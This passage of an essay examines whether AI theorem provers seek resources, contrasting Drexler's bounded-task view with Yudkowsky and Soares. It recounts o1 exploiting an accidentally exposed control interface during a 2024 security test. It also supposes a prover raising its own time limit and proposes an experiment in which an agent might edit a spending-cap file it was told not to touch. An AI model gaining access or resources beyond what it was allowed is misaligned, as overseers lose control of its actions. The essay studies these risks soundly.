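K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues instead in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that seeking resources makes sense for goals of indefinite scope and duration, whereas practical tasks usually have limits on both. For a limited task, long-term efforts to gain resources "would offer no net benefit" and would waste those the system already has. He gives "systems that prove theorems" as an example of intelligent systems that aren't agents in the usual sense. In a 2018 talk with the same title, he described AI as providing services "in bounded time with bounded resources".

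Drexler applies this to the meta level too, where choosing which system should do a task and supplying it with resources are also tasks with limits. The ETH Zurich router fits this description well. It uses a price the operator chose to decide whether to continue or start over, and the decision affects only the next few minutes of computing.

LEVER's predictions don't extend much further. Its dollar figures are token counts weighted by prices that the team fixed before the test, so they would have stayed the same if the provider had doubled its prices. Its search program contains no model of the provider, the electricity supply or the person paying the bill.

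AlphaProof's scheduler makes no predictions. If someone replaced Lean's results with coin flips, the scheduler would still raise a statement's budget after each reported failure. Any planning happened earlier, when people chose the scheduler's constants.

Such a schedule can work well without representing a goal. In 1993, Michael Luby and colleagues studied programs whose running time varies randomly between runs. Their schedule restarts a program after 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 4 units of time, and so on in a fixed pattern. They proved that its average total time is at most that of the best possible schedule multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the best schedule's time. The pattern is the same for every program, so it needs no information about the problem.

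Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all this, because they treat wanting as a matter of degree. The website's *The Road to Wanting* compares thermostats with wasps, which can deal with a wider range of problems, and describes a move away from "unswerving recipe-following" toward learning from experience. AlphaProof's scheduler is near the thermostat end. Developers have a reason to move schedulers away from that end, since better predictions save money. The ETH Zurich router, for example, saved more than twice as much compute when it used evidence from failed proofs as well as the number of attempts. But that evidence concerned Lean errors and similarities between proofs, and a router could get much better at using it without learning anything about the world outside the run.

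The two sides also interpret persistence differently. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it essential for hard problems. In h1, much of the persistence comes from a simple loop that starts another round whenever the checker rejects a proof. The *h1* paper compares each extra round to making a model think longer by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning.

The model and loop together still pursue a proof despite obstacles, so they may count as wanting one in the behavioral sense. But the operator can give them a new target by changing the Lean file. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about an AI that ends up with targets its developers didn't choose and can't easily replace. The system's persistence toward a replaceable target is weak evidence for that.

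Some people argue from human evolution that AI systems could develop drives, since drives such as hunger and ambition helped people achieve difficult things. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that evolution has shaped people's intuitions about intelligence, and that AI is different. h1 gives Drexler some support, because a developer can change how long it persists without retraining the model. But training could also make models persistent.

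The same 2019 report acknowledges a limit to Drexler's argument. It describes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark, from about 1990, that a program could pursue the best possible game of chess by "converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery". A goal with a narrow subject can therefore still call for unlimited resources. Protection against this comes from limits on time, cost or permitted actions.

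In another version of the story, also credited to Minsky, the machine uses up the Earth's resources trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the hypothesis with Claude in November, which is evidence that a system can contribute to mathematics this difficult without an unlimited goal. The proof doesn't refute Minsky, because his imaginary machine had no limits.

An AI system is also unusually easy to keep within limits when it works on mathematics. An AI trying to cure aging might need laboratories, tissue samples and permission to run trials, so many of its obstacles would be in the outside world. A prover's main obstacles are mathematical, and more computing power is often the only outside resource that would help. Success in proving theorems therefore only partly tests what Yudkowsky and Soares say about medicine.

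### Three properties the debate combines

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three abilities as one: choosing among computations, modeling the outside world, and acting to gain resources. A system can have any of these without the others. Russell and Wefald's Othello program chose which positions to examine but had no information beyond the game. A weather model predicts the outside world without deciding how much computer time it gets. An *autoscaler*, a program that many websites use, rents another server whenever traffic passes a set level, without needing to predict anything.

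The main cases combine these abilities in different ways:

| Who or what chooses | Basis for choosing among computations | Model of the world outside the run | Way to gain resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof's scheduler | A formula | None | None |
| LEVER's search program | Predicted cost | None | None |
| Claude, choosing a problem for Abramov | Its own judgment | Research papers and an anniversary | None described |
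| Claude, coordinating Anthropic's August run | Forecasts and reports | General knowledge, mostly applied to mathematics | Could launch subagents |
| OpenAI staff in the Navier–Stokes run | Benchmark results and the Euler proof | A rumor about other researchers | Could assign more agents |

All five choose among computations, but choosing which problem to work on depends more on the outside world. Claude's reasons for recommending Conway's conjecture, such as recent progress and an anniversary, came from outside the conjecture itself. To choose a good open problem, a model needs information about what other people have tried, what they would find interesting, and perhaps what they are about to publish.

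Current provers have much of that knowledge even when they don't need it for a proof. A participant in the 2021 *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* suggested that good theorem proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human-level abilities). The claim is hard to test because it depends on what counts as good proving and what full AGI requires. But the link between proving and general ability looks strong. Gemini in a simple loop solved nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof failed to solve on its own, and h1 also uses general language models. So a prover may have a model of the outside world even though its task is purely mathematical.

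In the Navier–Stokes run, people used their knowledge of the outside world to make the largest decisions, beginning with how to respond to a rumor. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both can be true, because the agents had freedom within a problem while staff moved them between problems.

The move also shows how an AI system can gain resources without seeking them. Agents succeeded on Euler, so staff concentrated agents on the related Navier–Stokes problem. Drexler uses *tropism* for a tendency like this, which local incentives produce without any overall planner. He says AI systems typically get resources by providing something valuable. The effect may still matter a great deal if companies keep giving more computing to whatever succeeds, but growth in a system's share of computing isn't evidence that the system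 planned it.

A system that would benefit from more resources may still not try to get them. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges arguments that predict power-seeking on the grounds that power is useful for many different goals. For a prover, the missing evidence would be whether it asks for more resources when they would help, and whether it looks for another way to get them if refused.

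### Where the limits on action come from

LEVER's search program can expand goals or stop. Better predictions wouldn't enable it to rent a server, because its code has no action for doing so. The language model that expands each goal can use Lean tools, read and write files, and run Python. What it can do with Python depends on the machine's permissions. The "no" for LEVER in the first table therefore holds for the search program, but for the language model it depends partly on how the operator has set up the computer.

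The agents in the Navier–Stokes run could also run code, but OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them throughout. These precautions would be unnecessary if working on mathematics were enough to prevent actions outside the run. They can also counteract the drives that Omohundro describes. Well-isolated agents should stay within their budgets even if his theory is right, so it isn't strong evidence against the theory when they do. OpenAI's account mentions no agent that sought more compute or tools than staff had provided, but an announcement of a major result might not list such incidents.

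Yudkowsky and Soares describe a 2024 computer security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which a program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. o1 found a control interface that the testers had accidentally left open, and used it to start a new copy of the program that revealed the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that o1 was trained to solve puzzles in general, not to hack. The model gained this unintended access because it helped with the task.

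A prover could encounter a similar opportunity. For example, Lean timeouts ended h1's attempts on Erdős problem 125. If a model in that position had access to the Lean server's settings, it might restart the server or raise its own time limit. Most operators would welcome the restart but might not welcome the higher limit. The model could treat both as ordinary repairs on the way to a proof.

Researchers could test directly whether a prover seeks more compute by giving it hard problems, a small budget, and a tool like the one in *OEIS Open* that reports the remaining budget. h1's standard prompt would be unsuitable because a model that believes its compute is unlimited has no reason to seek more.

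The experiment could have two versions. In one, the agent may request more budget at a stated price. If it asks less often as the price rises, and more often when it is close to a proof, it is probably weighing the price against the benefit. This would be evidence of planning, but not of misbehavior, since the agent is allowed to ask. In the other version, the spending cap is in a file that the agent can edit but has been told not to. Editing the file would be evidence that the agent will break a rule to gain resources.

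The second version would need many runs. If the agent edited the file in 1 percent of runs, a test with 100 runs would miss the behavior 37 percent of the time, and a test with 300 would miss it 5 percent of the time. With the $50 cap from *OEIS Open*, 300 runs would cost at most $15,000 if a control outside the agent's reach enforced the real limit.
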